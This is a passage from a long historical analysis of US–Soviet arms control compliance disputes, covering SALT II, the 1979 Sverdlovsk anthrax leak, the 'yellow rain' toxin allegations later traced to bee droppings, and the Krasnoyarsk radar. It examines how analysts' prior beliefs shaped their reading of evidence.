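Buchheim and Graybeal also disagreed about how much harm an accusation would do. Buchheim observed that Americans were preoccupied with catching the Soviets cheating, while the Soviets were preoccupied with not being called liars and cheats around the world. In private, the Soviets would put up with almost any question. Graybeal wanted to raise doubts as soon as the facts were established, because delay would feed suspicion and might encourage the Soviets to test American will further. He feared that leniency would invite worse behavior, as the deterrence model predicts, but he favored private queries, a method that fits the spiral model.

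The commissioners were not neutral judges of their own institution. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, described the commission in 1985 as a "diplomatic carpet" under which Soviet violations had been continuously swept. Halsted, a former arms control official, quoted him in a 1986 newspaper article, *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, and argued that the commission had settled every question satisfactorily until the Reagan administration stopped using it to look for answers.

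### The fight over SALT II

Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, and opponents used the SALT I record against it. Secrecy had helped the commissioners, but it now made their case hard to argue in public. Muskie told them that people would believe a specific charge without a specific answer before they believed a general assurance that all was well, so the committee asked the administration to declassify the hearing.

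Senator John Glenn had two worries that did not depend on any view of the Soviets. The first was that American negotiators were again relying on statements the Soviets had not accepted. Administration officials had testified that Soviet silence amounted to consent, but Graybeal disagreed: "Silence does not mean agreement." Glenn also doubted that a president who had spent millions of dollars promoting a treaty would report serious violations of it soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, because he thought supporters of arms control had the most to lose from letting doubts grow. There is some evidence for both views. The United States did raise the SS-19 issue, but almost two years after the first test, partly because analysts needed time to measure the missile and partly because officials could not agree on how to approach the problem.

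Humphrey argued that the new treaty would be harder to verify because it limited the characteristics of missiles as well as the number of launchers. For example, a light ICBM would count as a new type if it differed from existing missiles by more than 5% in certain measurements, but American estimates of the volume of existing missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10%. The United States had also lost its listening posts in Iran, and the Soviets were encoding more of the data that their missiles transmitted during tests. These objections concerned the limits of American monitoring, so someone with no fixed opinion of Soviet honesty could share them.

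Past cheating probably did not decide the outcome. Wallop, who had strong reason to stress the issue, wrote that past violations played only "a minor role" in the debate of 1979 and 1980, which was mainly about whether arms control had made the United States safer. He also wrote that the Senate rejected the case for the treaty, but the Senate never voted on it. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty, and both governments said they would observe its limits for the time being.

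## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and yellow rain, from 1979 onward

While the Senate was arguing over SALT II, American officials began to suspect the Soviet Union of breaking the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans making or stockpiling germ weapons and toxins (poisons that living things produce), but permits research. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans their use in war. Neither agreement had a private commission like the one for SALT, or an agreed procedure for investigating a suspected breach on the ground.

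US officials charged that anthrax had leaked from a Soviet weapons laboratory and killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and that Soviet-backed forces were spraying toxins, known as "yellow rain", on their enemies in Southeast Asia. They were right about the leak, but most of the evidence for yellow rain was later discredited. The US government has never withdrawn the yellow rain charge. Some of the same people judged both cases, which makes it easier to see how their beliefs affected their conclusions.

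### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock. People usually catch it by handling or eating infected animals, but a fine cloud of its spores is deadly to breathe, which makes it a possible weapon. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow.

The first accurate report of the outbreak's place and time appeared in January 1980 in *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt. Its anonymous source described an explosion at a military site, a cloud of bacteria and roughly a thousand deaths. Meselson (1988) described what followed in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. In mid-March the US embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry for an explanation. Before the Soviets replied, White House leaks set off worldwide accusations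 of a treaty violation. The Soviet reply, a few days later, was that private owners had illegally sold meat from infected animals and people had eaten it. Washington rejected this explanation and kept most of its evidence secret.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had a personal history with the treaty. *Armed With Integrity* (Wade, 1994) attributes President Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons partly to Meselson's lobbying. In 1980 Meselson advised the government working group that investigated the outbreak. He then spent years asking Moscow for more information, and in August 1986 met four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the epidemic. Two of them and a colleague toured the United States in April 1988 and presented their account to more than 200 specialists.

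The physicians said that 96 people had fallen ill, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with skin anthrax, and that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. They blamed a 29-ton lot of bone meal, a feed supplement, that a plant 15 km from the city had failed to sterilize properly. By their account, the plant put it on sale on 25 March, the first animal fell ill on 29 March, and the first patients entered the hospital on 4 April. They said almost a third of the intestinal patients worked at one ceramics factory, where infected meat had gone on sale.

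Meselson had reasons for calling this account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. Anthrax was common among the region's livestock, with 35 outbreaks recorded between 1956 and 1968. In 1927, 27 people in the Russian city of Yaroslavl had died of intestinal anthrax, probably from eating sausage. Inhaled and intestinal anthrax are hard to distinguish by symptoms alone, but V. N. Nikiforov, who had set up the unit for patients, showed autopsy photographs of intestinal bleeding and reported no inflammation of the lungs. An American exchange scientist who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May had not noticed an outbreak, which was hard to reconcile with talk of a thousand deaths.

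These were good reasons to think that tainted meat *could* have caused the outbreak. But a government hiding a leak would also have wanted a medically sound story, had the experts to write it, and could have chosen which photographs to show. Because nearly all of the account came from officials of the accused state, its plausibility was weak evidence that it was true. The officials said little about the military site. P. N. Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had overseen the response, referred questions about the site's purpose to the Defense Ministry.

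Meselson still wanted independent scientists to examine survivors and compile data on the epidemic, and he wanted the Soviets to open the military site. But he clearly leaned toward a natural cause, writing that further Soviet information might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" about this. The editorial printed above his article, in the journal of the Federation of American Scientists, went further and called the evidence behind the US charges "largely discredited".

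### The victims and the wind

In May 1992 a Moscow newspaper quoted Russian president Boris Yeltsin as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. He gave no details, and the chairman of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon expressed doubt. A team that Meselson led to the city in June 1992 and August 1993 found much better evidence. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) worked out where the victims had been when they breathed in the spores.

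The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team identified the victims from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of them to learn where each victim had lived and worked. The team also copied names and dates from gravestones and used notes on 42 autopsies. The Russian pathologists who had performed those autopsies had by then published evidence that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores, which contradicted what Nikiforov had told the Americans.

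The team knew both the home and workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors, and mapped each one's probable daytime location in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran from the military laboratory, known as Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three other patients worked outside the strip but lived in it. Three of the remaining six had jobs that might have taken them into the strip, such as driving a truck.

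The movements of five victims who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the exposure. All five had attended army reservist classes at a base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and everyone went home each evening. Records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2% of the readings during the rest of April. Farther out along the same line, livestock died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant 50 km away. The first documented animal deaths were on 5 April.

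If bad meat had caused the outbreak, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the victims to have lived or worked in a strip along the line of one day's wind, whereas a leak would make that pattern almost inevitable. A leak also explains the cases at the ceramics factory, which Soviet physicians had presented as a cluster of meat eaters, because the factory's pipe shop was about 2.8 km downwind of the laboratory. Neither explanation neatly accounts for the absence of victims younger than 24 in the 1994 study. The Soviets had said that families saved scarce meat for working adults. Meselson and colleagues suggested that older people may be more susceptible but left the point unexplained.

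The accusers had overestimated the size of the release. The study estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped. According to Wade, US intelligence agencies had believed that about 10 kilograms escaped, at least ten thousand times as much.

The small amount of anthrax released reopened the legal question, because it could conceivably have come from a large but permitted research experiment. Wade asked why Moscow had gone to such lengths to deceive if it had only been a research accident. Secrecy is only modest evidence here, since the Soviet government did not publish even ordinary health statistics in those years. Better evidence came from several senior defectors who had worked in the Soviet biological weapons program. Their testimony has established that the program was massive, according to Tucker's *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (2001). Some Russian officials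 still blame tainted meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World Discovering*.

### Haig's charge

In the 1960s the CIA secretly recruited thousands of Hmong, a highland people, in Laos to fight Laotian and North Vietnamese communists. After the communists won in 1975, they attacked the Hmong who kept resisting, and tens of thousands of Hmong fled to camps in Thailand. Some refugees said aircraft had released colored smoke or a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and that people then vomited, bled, blistered and died. Khmer Rouge guerrillas fighting the Vietnamese in Cambodia told similar stories from 1978, and so did Afghans after the Soviet invasion.

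President Carter's officials protested to Moscow and its allies in 1979, and in August 1980 they published a 125-page dossier on the alleged attacks. The Heritage Foundation still praised the Reagan administration for worrying less than its predecessor about "upsetting the Soviets". Carter's officials had not identified a poison, because the symptoms matched no known chemical weapon and the Army's laboratory found none in the samples that refugees handed in. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an Army toxicologist, proposed trichothecenes, toxins that certain molds produce on grain.

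On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, used declassified memoranda to show that this evidence consisted of one analysis of one sample of leaves and stems from Cambodia, in which Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota had found three trichothecenes. A note accompanying the sample recorded that mold was growing on it. The sample reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill, but the soldiers had seen no aircraft spraying and no chemical shells. A State Department doctor who examined the patients thought that chronic malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue could explain their condition.

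Watson and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish the result before another laboratory had confirmed it. Ten days before the speech, Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's bureau for political-military affairs, advised Haig to keep the finding from the press for the moment. His reason, however, was to secure "the maximum impact from this issue".

### Witnesses

Haig and his successor, George Shultz, sent Congress detailed reports in March and November 1982. Together the reports listed some 400 alleged attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Thailand, none of them witnessed by a Western observer, according to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). The official figures for Laos alone came to at least 6,500 deaths up to December 1981. There was a reported Western witness in Afghanistan. A State Department analyst said that Bernd de Bruin, a Dutch journalist, had filmed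 a Soviet helicopter dropping canisters that gave off a yellow cloud, and that de Bruin had then blistered and fallen ill.

The refugees' stories seemed to agree on a distinctive set of symptoms, which had pointed Watson to trichothecenes. Guillemin later went through the records of 217 interviews and found much less agreement. Five people described the full set, and only 8% mentioned bloody vomiting, 10% bloody diarrhea, and 21% rashes or blisters.

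The interviewing had been poor. Tucker reports that officials asked leading questions that assumed there had been attacks, and that Hmong military leaders chose the interviewees. Many refugees also hoped that cooperating would win them asylum. When a joint State and Defense Department team re-interviewed some of the same people between 1983 and 1985, it could confirm little or nothing. One resistance leader who had lived for eight years near Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, told the team that he had never experienced one.

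The critics' case also has limits, because testimony obtained through leading questions is unreliable but may still be true. Bruno Schiefer, a Canadian veterinary pathologist and expert on mold toxins, allowed for exaggeration and propaganda but thought it highly unlikely that the essentials of so many reports were imaginary. A United Nations team, which Laos and Vietnam kept out of their territory, concluded in December 1982 that the charges remained unproven but that it could not disregard the circumstantial evidence.

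### Toxins in leaves and blood

After Haig's speech, the Minnesota laboratory and another at Rutgers University reported more positive results. Tucker puts the total at six environmental samples, mostly from vegetation or scrapings, and blood, urine or tissue from 20 people. Other laboratories could not reproduce these results. The Army's Chemical Systems Laboratory examined more than 80 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes, even in a yellow powder in which Minnesota had reported relatively large amounts. British scientists at Porton Down, the government's chemical defense laboratory, tested about 50 environmental samples and 20 of blood and urine, and all were negative. French and Swedish defense laboratories found nothing either.

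Supporters of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down while the samples sat on the shelf. This was a reasonable objection, and P. J. Hannan of the US Naval Research Laboratory found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But his result also counts against the original finding. An American official received the Cambodian sample in March 1981, and it reached Minnesota in July. If toxins vanish from leaves within days, toxins found on a leaf after four months are more likely to have come from mold growing on it, or from a laboratory error, than from an attack.

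The positive blood tests were more alarming than the leaf results because contamination on a leaf could not explain them. But in 1982 Canadian scientists also found trichothecenes in five of 270 Thais, or about 2%, who said they had not been exposed. In the American program, 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive, or 18%. At face value, a positive test was nearly ten times as likely in an alleged victim. But different laboratories ran the tests, and the two groups ate different food. Watson objected that the Thais were soldiers in Bangkok with access to refrigerators, where she said molds could produce one of the toxins. The control samples in the American program were all negative, but investigators never checked whether those people had eaten the same food as the alleged victims.

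Even a genuine positive shows only that a toxin entered someone's body, and the toxin could have come from food. Meselson noted that 23 of 26 positive samples dated from the end of the dry season, when food was short and people were most likely to eat moldy grain. Watson answered that T-2, the most important of the toxins, had never turned up in high concentrations in a tropical country, and that nobody knew of any disease in Southeast Asia caused by eating such grain.

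An autopsy also did little to settle the dispute. Kucewicz (1985), in *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone*, described the death of a Khmer Rouge soldier a month after Vietnamese shells had exploded upwind of his camp. Mirocha and Joseph Rosen of Rutgers each found trichothecenes in the tissues, and a journal article concluded that a chemical weapon had killed him. Christopher Green, the CIA official who had chaired the government's working group on the charges, co-wrote the article. The toxins were most concentrated in the man's stomach and intestines, as they would be if he had eaten them, but he could also have inhaled large particles, coughed them up and swallowed them.

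### Defectors and intercepts

Some of the evidence did not depend on refugees' accounts. Defectors from Laos and Vietnam described Soviet advisers unloading chemical weapons in Ho Chi Minh City and training Vietnamese troops to use them. A Laotian pilot said he had fired rockets of "poison smoke" at Hmong villages. ABC News reported in 1981 that Thai and American eavesdroppers had identified Soviet officers at chemical depots in Laos. Analysts also learned that moldy grain had killed thousands in the Soviet region of Orenburg in 1944, and that Moscow had then ordered intensive research into mold toxins.

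A secret intelligence estimate of February 1982 called toxin warfare "the one hypothesis that best fits all the evidence". It conceded that the evidence of a Soviet role was not scientific proof, but called the case "thoroughly convincing". Tucker compares the reasoning to weaving, in which no strand could stand alone but together they seemed to form a coherent tapestry. But some of the evidence added almost nothing. The Soviet government would have studied mold toxins at Orenburg anyway, because its peasants were dying of moldy bread. The depots and chemical officers added little more, since both armies would have needed them for the tear gas and marker smoke in use in the region.

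The pilot's testimony is harder to dismiss. He was a participant, and he said that his commanders had warned him to fly unusually high. But he described smoke from rockets, not yellow drops from the sky, and a strong riot-control agent might explain the warning. No investigator recovered a shell, bomb or fragment that carried the toxins. Outsiders cannot assess the intercepts because most of the material remains secret, and the government refused several of Tucker's requests to release it.

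### Pollen

Nobody had identified the main component of the yellow spots until January 1982, when a scientist at Porton Down put a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw pollen. Laboratories in several countries found the same. Meselson and Robinson count at least 100 samples of yellow spots and powders, all of them mainly pollen.

American officials disclosed the presence of pollen in November 1982 and presented it as part of the weapon. Gary Crocker of the State Department said that the pollen was of a kind that insects or commercial suppliers collect, and that the grains were the right size to stay in the body. Watson added that once the drops had dried, people could stir up the dust and inhale it with the toxins. She called it a "very clever mixture". About a week later, a US representative told the United Nations that there was good evidence of "commercially-produced pollen as a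 carrier".

Tests contradicted that explanation. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A factory batch would have been much more uniform. The dried material did not readily form dust. The grains were also empty shells, as they are after a bee has digested the contents.

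In April 1983 Meselson described the spots by telephone to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied bees in Thailand, and Seeley recognized them as bee droppings. Nobody then knew whether Asian honeybees defecated together in large enough numbers to look like rain. The following March, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, stood under such a shower in northern Thailand. It lasted about five minutes and left roughly 200 spots per square meter over an acre or more. The bees were flying too high to notice easily. A press report that April, *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces*, quoted an unnamed State Department official who conceded that bees might account for some of the samples. The embassy's investigators were later caught in a shower too.

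A similar scare had occurred in China in 1976, when villagers in Jiangsu province saw yellow drops fall from the sky, called them "yellow rain" and feared that aircraft were spraying poison. Chinese scientists found pollen and bees but no unusual illness. In 1989 a Canadian and a Malaysian biologist established a reason for the bees' defecation flights, according to Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018). The bees lose about 20% of their weight on these flights, which helps them keep their larvae from overheating on hot days.

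### Explanations that absorb contrary evidence

The officials' reply about pollen shows how a belief can survive evidence that should have overturned it. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the yellow spots are a weapon, with bee droppings as the only alternative. Before anyone uses a microscope, he gives a Soviet toxin weapon a 1 in 100 chance of consisting mostly of pollen, whereas bee droppings are certain to. Finding mostly pollen therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/100, which lowers his odds from 9 to 1 to 9 to 100, and his confidence from 90% to about 8%.

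Now suppose that after the discovery he decides the Soviets must have added pollen to help the toxin reach the lungs. A weapon designed that way would certainly contain pollen, so he counts the finding as neutral and stays at 90%. He overlooks that he has changed hypotheses. Before the discovery, "a toxin weapon made mostly of pollen" was a hundred times less probable than "a toxin weapon", but he has given it the same probability.

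Such a reply also makes a charge harder to refute. Botanists could check the officials' claim that the pollen was commercial, and they did. After that, officials fell back on a claim that nobody could check. When a reporter asked John Hawes, a State Department official, why there should be pollen in every sample, he answered that he had no idea how the Soviets made the stuff, adding, "We've not been in their factory." If the Soviets might have put anything into the weapon for unknown reasons, then the hypothesis that it exists no longer predicts anything, and no laboratory result can count for or against it.

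The skeptics adjusted their explanation as well. At first Meselson accepted that the toxins were real and suggested that they occurred naturally in food and bee droppings. He then sent 13 paired samples of food and droppings from Thailand to laboratories in Canada and Britain, and all tested negative. In 1985 he told Kucewicz that his original theory was "not very attractive any more" and suggested that perhaps there had been no toxins at all. Kucewicz fairly complained that an article Meselson and four colleagues published that month did not mention the negative results. Meselson blamed limits on the article's length.

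The skeptics blamed moldy food when a test was positive and faulty chemistry when it could not be repeated. An opponent could say that no result could disprove their position either, but the faulty chemistry explanation was testable. If Minnesota's positives were errors, other competent laboratories should have failed to find toxins, including in portions of the same samples, and Porton Down and the US Army reported finding none.

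### Later reviews and what remains in dispute

Tucker concluded in 2001 that it remained a mystery whether anyone had used toxin weapons in Laos and Cambodia. But because the refugee accounts and the samples were both in doubt, he thought the burden of proof lay with those who said secret evidence existed. He cited a 1994 assessment by three scientists at an Army research center, who called the affair "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation". Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons program, told Tucker he could not imagine such toxins being mass-produced without his knowledge, but admitted that other ministries ran programs he had not seen. Tucker also raised the possibility of an unidentified chemical agent. Communist forces in Vietnam had apparently used one in 1968 and 1969 to incapacitate American troops rather than kill them.

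Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reached the more suspicious conclusion that someone had used lethal chemical or toxin agents in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but they could not tell which agents, who was ultimately responsible or with what intent. Rebecca Katz, who also worked as a consultant to the State Department, had obtained 8,529 pages of declassified documents. She and Burton Singer, a Princeton demographer, combined these with published material and 48 interviews and divided the evidence into 12 blocks, such as medical records, autopsy results and intelligence reports. They scored each block for trustworthiness and for how strongly it supported each of three hypotheses. On a scale of 0 to 10, deliberate attack averaged 7.6, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3.0.

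Their most important finding is that, between 1979 and 1982, more than 60% of refugees' reports matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. They also raise real difficulties for the bee explanation. Some samples that tested positive for T-2 contained no pollen. A quarter of the alleged attacks did not involve aircraft, and witnesses often described colors other than yellow. The bees are not known to make such flights in Afghanistan, where there were 69 alleged attacks. Bee droppings also would not explain the reported deaths.

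The scores, however, are less reliable than their decimal places imply. Several blocks (the attack data, the Hmong interviews and the comparison of claims across countries) rest largely on the same refugees, so the method counts their testimony more than once. Katz and Singer scored the detailed descriptions of attacks as strong support for attacks and no support for fabrication, although people who invent attacks also supply details. The 60% match has no baseline for comparison. Refugees were fleeing places with fighting and aircraft overhead, so many of their reports would have matched battles and flight paths with or without poison. The method gave the right answer when Katz and Singer tested it on Sverdlovsk, but by then the evidence included the findings of Meselson's team. Katz and Singer did warn that a researcher's bias could greatly affect the scores, and they published the documents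 so that others could repeat the analysis.

Their conclusion about Afghanistan also conflicts with testimony by Robert Gates. At his 1991 confirmation hearings to lead the CIA, he admitted that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false", but did not say why.

Many Hmong have never accepted the bee explanation. In 2012 the public radio program Radiolab interviewed Eng Yang, who said he had survived yellow rain. His niece, the writer Kao Kalia Yang, interpreted. The hosts told him that a Harvard scientist had identified the substance as bee droppings and pressed him on whether he had seen any aircraft. The interview ended in distress and anger. Hillmer and Yang (2017), in *Ignorance as Bias*, criticized the program for leaving out Katz's research and for not translating Eng Yang's remark that the Hmong harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked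 like.

His remark is relevant but not decisive. A person may know what droppings near a nest look like without recognizing a shower of them from a swarm out of sight. Akratanakul, who studied bees professionally, said he had never noticed such deposits until the controversy arose. When investigators showed Hmong refugees leaves spotted with bee droppings, some identified the spots as the poison. The Hmong objection is stronger on the deaths, because identifying the spots does not explain why people died. Meselson and Robinson attribute the casualties to disease, explosives, riot-control agents and phosphorus. That is credible for people under bombardment and short of food, but nobody examined most of the dead.

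The yellow material that refugees handed in was bee droppings, and no laboratory outside the original two confirmed the toxins in samples from Southeast Asia. It is still unknown whether Laotian or Vietnamese forces sometimes used another chemical, and whether it killed anyone. Presidential reports on Soviet compliance kept repeating both the yellow rain and Sverdlovsk charges. Washington has let the Afghan allegation drop but not the Southeast Asian one. When Tucker spoke to Crocker, Watson and another of the original analysts, all three stood by their conclusion.

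### How beliefs entered on each side

The accusers' hostile view of Moscow was a defensible starting point. The Soviet Union did have a large illegal weapons program, and anyone who suspected this in 1981 was right to think toxin warfare more likely as a result. But officials who already thought an attack likely asked whether each piece of evidence fitted one, and seldom asked how often the same evidence would appear without one. They therefore counted chemical depots, illness among guerrillas in a malarial forest, and even pollen as confirmation.

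Their view of Soviet motives matched the deterrence model. Barry Erlick, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Tucker that the Soviets had been testing how well the West could detect a new weapon and how it would respond. He believed they had learned that they could use toxins "with impunity as long as Westerners were not attacked". Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, argued instead that the evidence justified speaking out even if it might not have been enough to convict, because waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. This argument does not require a high probability of guilt, but it does require honesty about the probability, and Haig had announced a finding rather than a suspicion. Burt's memorandum suggests that politics helped determine when Haig made the announcement, whatever he believed.

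The skeptics' beliefs are harder to document. In *Bee-Feces Theory Still Has No Sting* (1987), the *Wall Street Journal* described Meselson as one of the convention's intellectual fathers and portrayed him as insisting that the Soviets would surely not violate "his treaty". Mirocha likewise told Hillmer and Yang that Meselson had a motive to clear the Soviet Union. Both opposed Meselson, and neither cited a statement by him to that effect. In his 1988 article, he argued from medicine and said little about Soviet aims.

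Meselson held the evidence in the two cases to different standards. On yellow rain, he and his colleagues insisted on proper control samples, a documented chain of custody and confirmation by independent laboratories. The slides and figures that the Soviet physicians brought to America met none of these standards, yet he found them persuasive enough to say that the American account of Sverdlovsk needed review. He may have trusted fellow scientists more than intelligence officials. He had also just seen the yellow rain charge discredited, and the editorial above his article treated the two charges as a pair. Some distrust was fair, since Washington was asking the public to take classified evidence on faith. But the evidence that yellow rain in Laos was bee droppings had no bearing on what had happened in Sverdlovsk. Mirocha later made the same mistake in reverse when he cited Meselson's error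 over Sverdlovsk as a reason to doubt his bee explanation.

Meselson changed his mind about Sverdlovsk once he could interview the families and map the victims, and his study is now the best evidence against his earlier view. Nobody could do a comparable investigation in Laos or Cambodia. Investigators could not visit the sites during the alleged attacks, and according to Katz and Singer the samples no longer exist.

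## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

In July 1983 American analysts studying satellite photographs found that the Soviet Union was building a radar more than 80 meters high near Abalakovo, a village north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. US agencies agreed from the start that it broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted this in 1989. But the agencies disagreed about its purpose. It could be an early-warning station built where the treaty did not allow one, or the first part of a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

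### Why the treaty limited radars

An ordinary radar turns a dish to point its beam. A phased-array radar has a fixed face covered with small antennas, and a computer steers the beam by adjusting the timing of the signal at each one. The beam can jump across the sky almost instantly, so a single radar can follow many objects at once. A large phased-array radar can detect warheads thousands of kilometers away.

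Such a radar can give early warning that missiles are on the way. It may also help with battle management, which means tracking each warhead precisely enough to direct interceptors at it. The 1972 negotiators wanted to allow early warning, which they thought was stabilizing, but to confine battle management to the permitted ABM sites. They concentrated on large radars because these take so long to build. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) cites an estimate of five to seven years for a Soviet one, with the construction visible to satellites. A government could make interceptors and launchers in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, but if it still had to build the radars, its rival could expect years of notice before a nationwide defense was ready.

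The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A coastal radar facing the sea detects an approaching missile earliest, but the warheads soon pass over it, and its fixed face cannot follow them to targets inland. A radar deep inside the country and pointed across it can keep tracking warheads as they come down, and its operators could pass the data to interceptors.

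In a statement attached to the treaty, the two sides agreed not to deploy phased-array radars above a certain size and power, but they made exceptions, including one for radars that tracked objects in outer space. Those radars could be built anywhere. The United States had asked for the right to approve them, and then for advance notice, but the Soviets had refused both. A large radar in the middle of Siberia could therefore be legal or illegal depending on what the Soviets meant to use it for.

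### What the photographs showed

There was little doubt about the structure itself. The National Photographic Interpretation Center reported in *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) that the radar had a transmitter and a receiver in separate buildings 840 meters apart. It stood about 760 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across eastern Siberia. The receiver was 95 meters long and would apparently be 86 meters high, the same size as the receivers at three other Soviet sites that the analysts regarded as early-warning stations. From the pace of work at those sites, they estimated that crews had already been building at Krasnoyarsk for two to two and a half years. Some observers blamed the late discovery on poor satellite coverage, but Koch and colleagues point out that analysts had little reason to search that part of Siberia.

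Analysts had to infer the radar's purpose from where it stood, which way it faced, how it was designed and what area it would cover, because no photograph could show that purpose directly.

### The Soviet claim: tracking satellites

The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission a few months after finding it. The Soviet delegation replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge whether it complied until it was working. Accepting the second point would have made the rule useless, since the negotiators had wanted to catch such radars during the years of construction. The Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* quoted an American source who asked whether 100 new missile silos would be violations only after the Soviets put missiles in them.

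The space-tracking claim was easier to test. Satellites can cross any part of the sky, so a station that follows them has to look high as well as low, whereas attacking missiles first appear near the horizon. The angle at which an antenna's face leans back is therefore a clue to its use. The photographic analysts compared the angles of several Soviet radars:

| Radar | Function, according to US analysts | Tilt of the antenna face |
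|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk and three others of its type | Early warning | 20° |
| Hen House (older type) | Early warning | 20° |
| Hen House, satellite-tracking version | Satellite tracking | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, used together |
| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | Battle management | 25° |
| Pushkino, near Moscow | Guiding interceptors | 30°, on four faces |

The Soviets used four angles together to watch satellites, and Krasnoyarsk had only one of them. The tilt and the building's dimensions are not independent evidence, because both are part of the standard early-warning design. But it is hard to see why planners would have chosen that design, and pointed the radar at a gap in their early-warning coverage, if they mainly wanted to watch satellites.

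The claim contained some truth. Early-warning radars can also track satellites, as the American Pave Paws radars did. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, writes that the Soviets planned to use their whole radar network for space surveillance, and that Krasnoyarsk would certainly have contributed. But it was the same type of radar as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. If a secondary use qualified a radar for the exception, either side could have built early-warning radars wherever it liked.

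John Pike and Jonathan Rich defended a version of the Soviet explanation in the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). They considered four possible uses and rejected three. They judged the radar a poor satellite tracker and not well suited to missile defense, and noted that the Soviets were building it openly, without the other preparations a nationwide defense would require. They rejected early warning because they thought the location would make it a "late warning radar". It was over 5,000 km from the Bering Sea, and at that distance the curve of the Earth hides everything below an altitude of about 2,600 km. A radar at Tiksi on the Arctic coast, or at Komsomolsk in the Far East, would have seen American missiles much sooner. The remaining use was aiming anti-satellite weapons, which might count as tracking objects in space.

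An argument by elimination works only if each rejection is sound, and Pike and Rich's rejection of early warning was not. They had shown that better sites existed, but not that Soviet planners would have chosen them. They considered whether permafrost and a lack of railways had ruled those sites out, but dismissed the idea because ships could supply Tiksi and the United States had built radars in equally harsh places. Their policy views may have made the anti-satellite theory more attractive to them. They feared that mishandling the charge would destroy the ABM Treaty, and openly said that an anti-satellite radar was a much less troubling conclusion than a flagrant violation.

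### Early warning from the wrong place

The Krasnoyarsk radar covered the northeast, the one direction from which other Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles. The photographic analysts pointed this out in January 1984. In June 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar's primary mission was to detect and track ballistic missiles and that it would close the last gap in the network. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the agency also explained the odd location: the site was near transport, and building there saved money. The CIA's report remained secret until 2000.

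Some officials had reached the same view earlier. In *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* (Gelb, 1985), an unnamed administration expert said that the Soviets had built the radar inland, near the Trans-Siberian railway, where they could maintain it, and that they "hope they could pass it off as a space-tracker." Other analysts told Gelb that the Soviets had once built two stations in the northern tundra but could not keep them running.

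Senior officials objected that an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk made little sense. For a missile launched from a submarine, the inland site would shorten Moscow's 22 minutes of warning by about six. This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on how much the Soviets valued those minutes. Podvig found that in practice they required their network only to detect a large attack, and that it never covered every possible launch area. The American missiles that could exploit the northeastern gap were on submarines in the Pacific and were not suited to destroying Soviet missiles in their silos, so they were an unlikely choice for a first strike. Podvig was explaining why Russia could later tolerate the gap, but the same reasoning suggests that Soviet planners could have accepted slow warning there to save money. Officials who were sure that Moscow would never give up six minutes were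 making much the same assumption that Team B had criticized the CIA for making, that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

### The battle-management dispute

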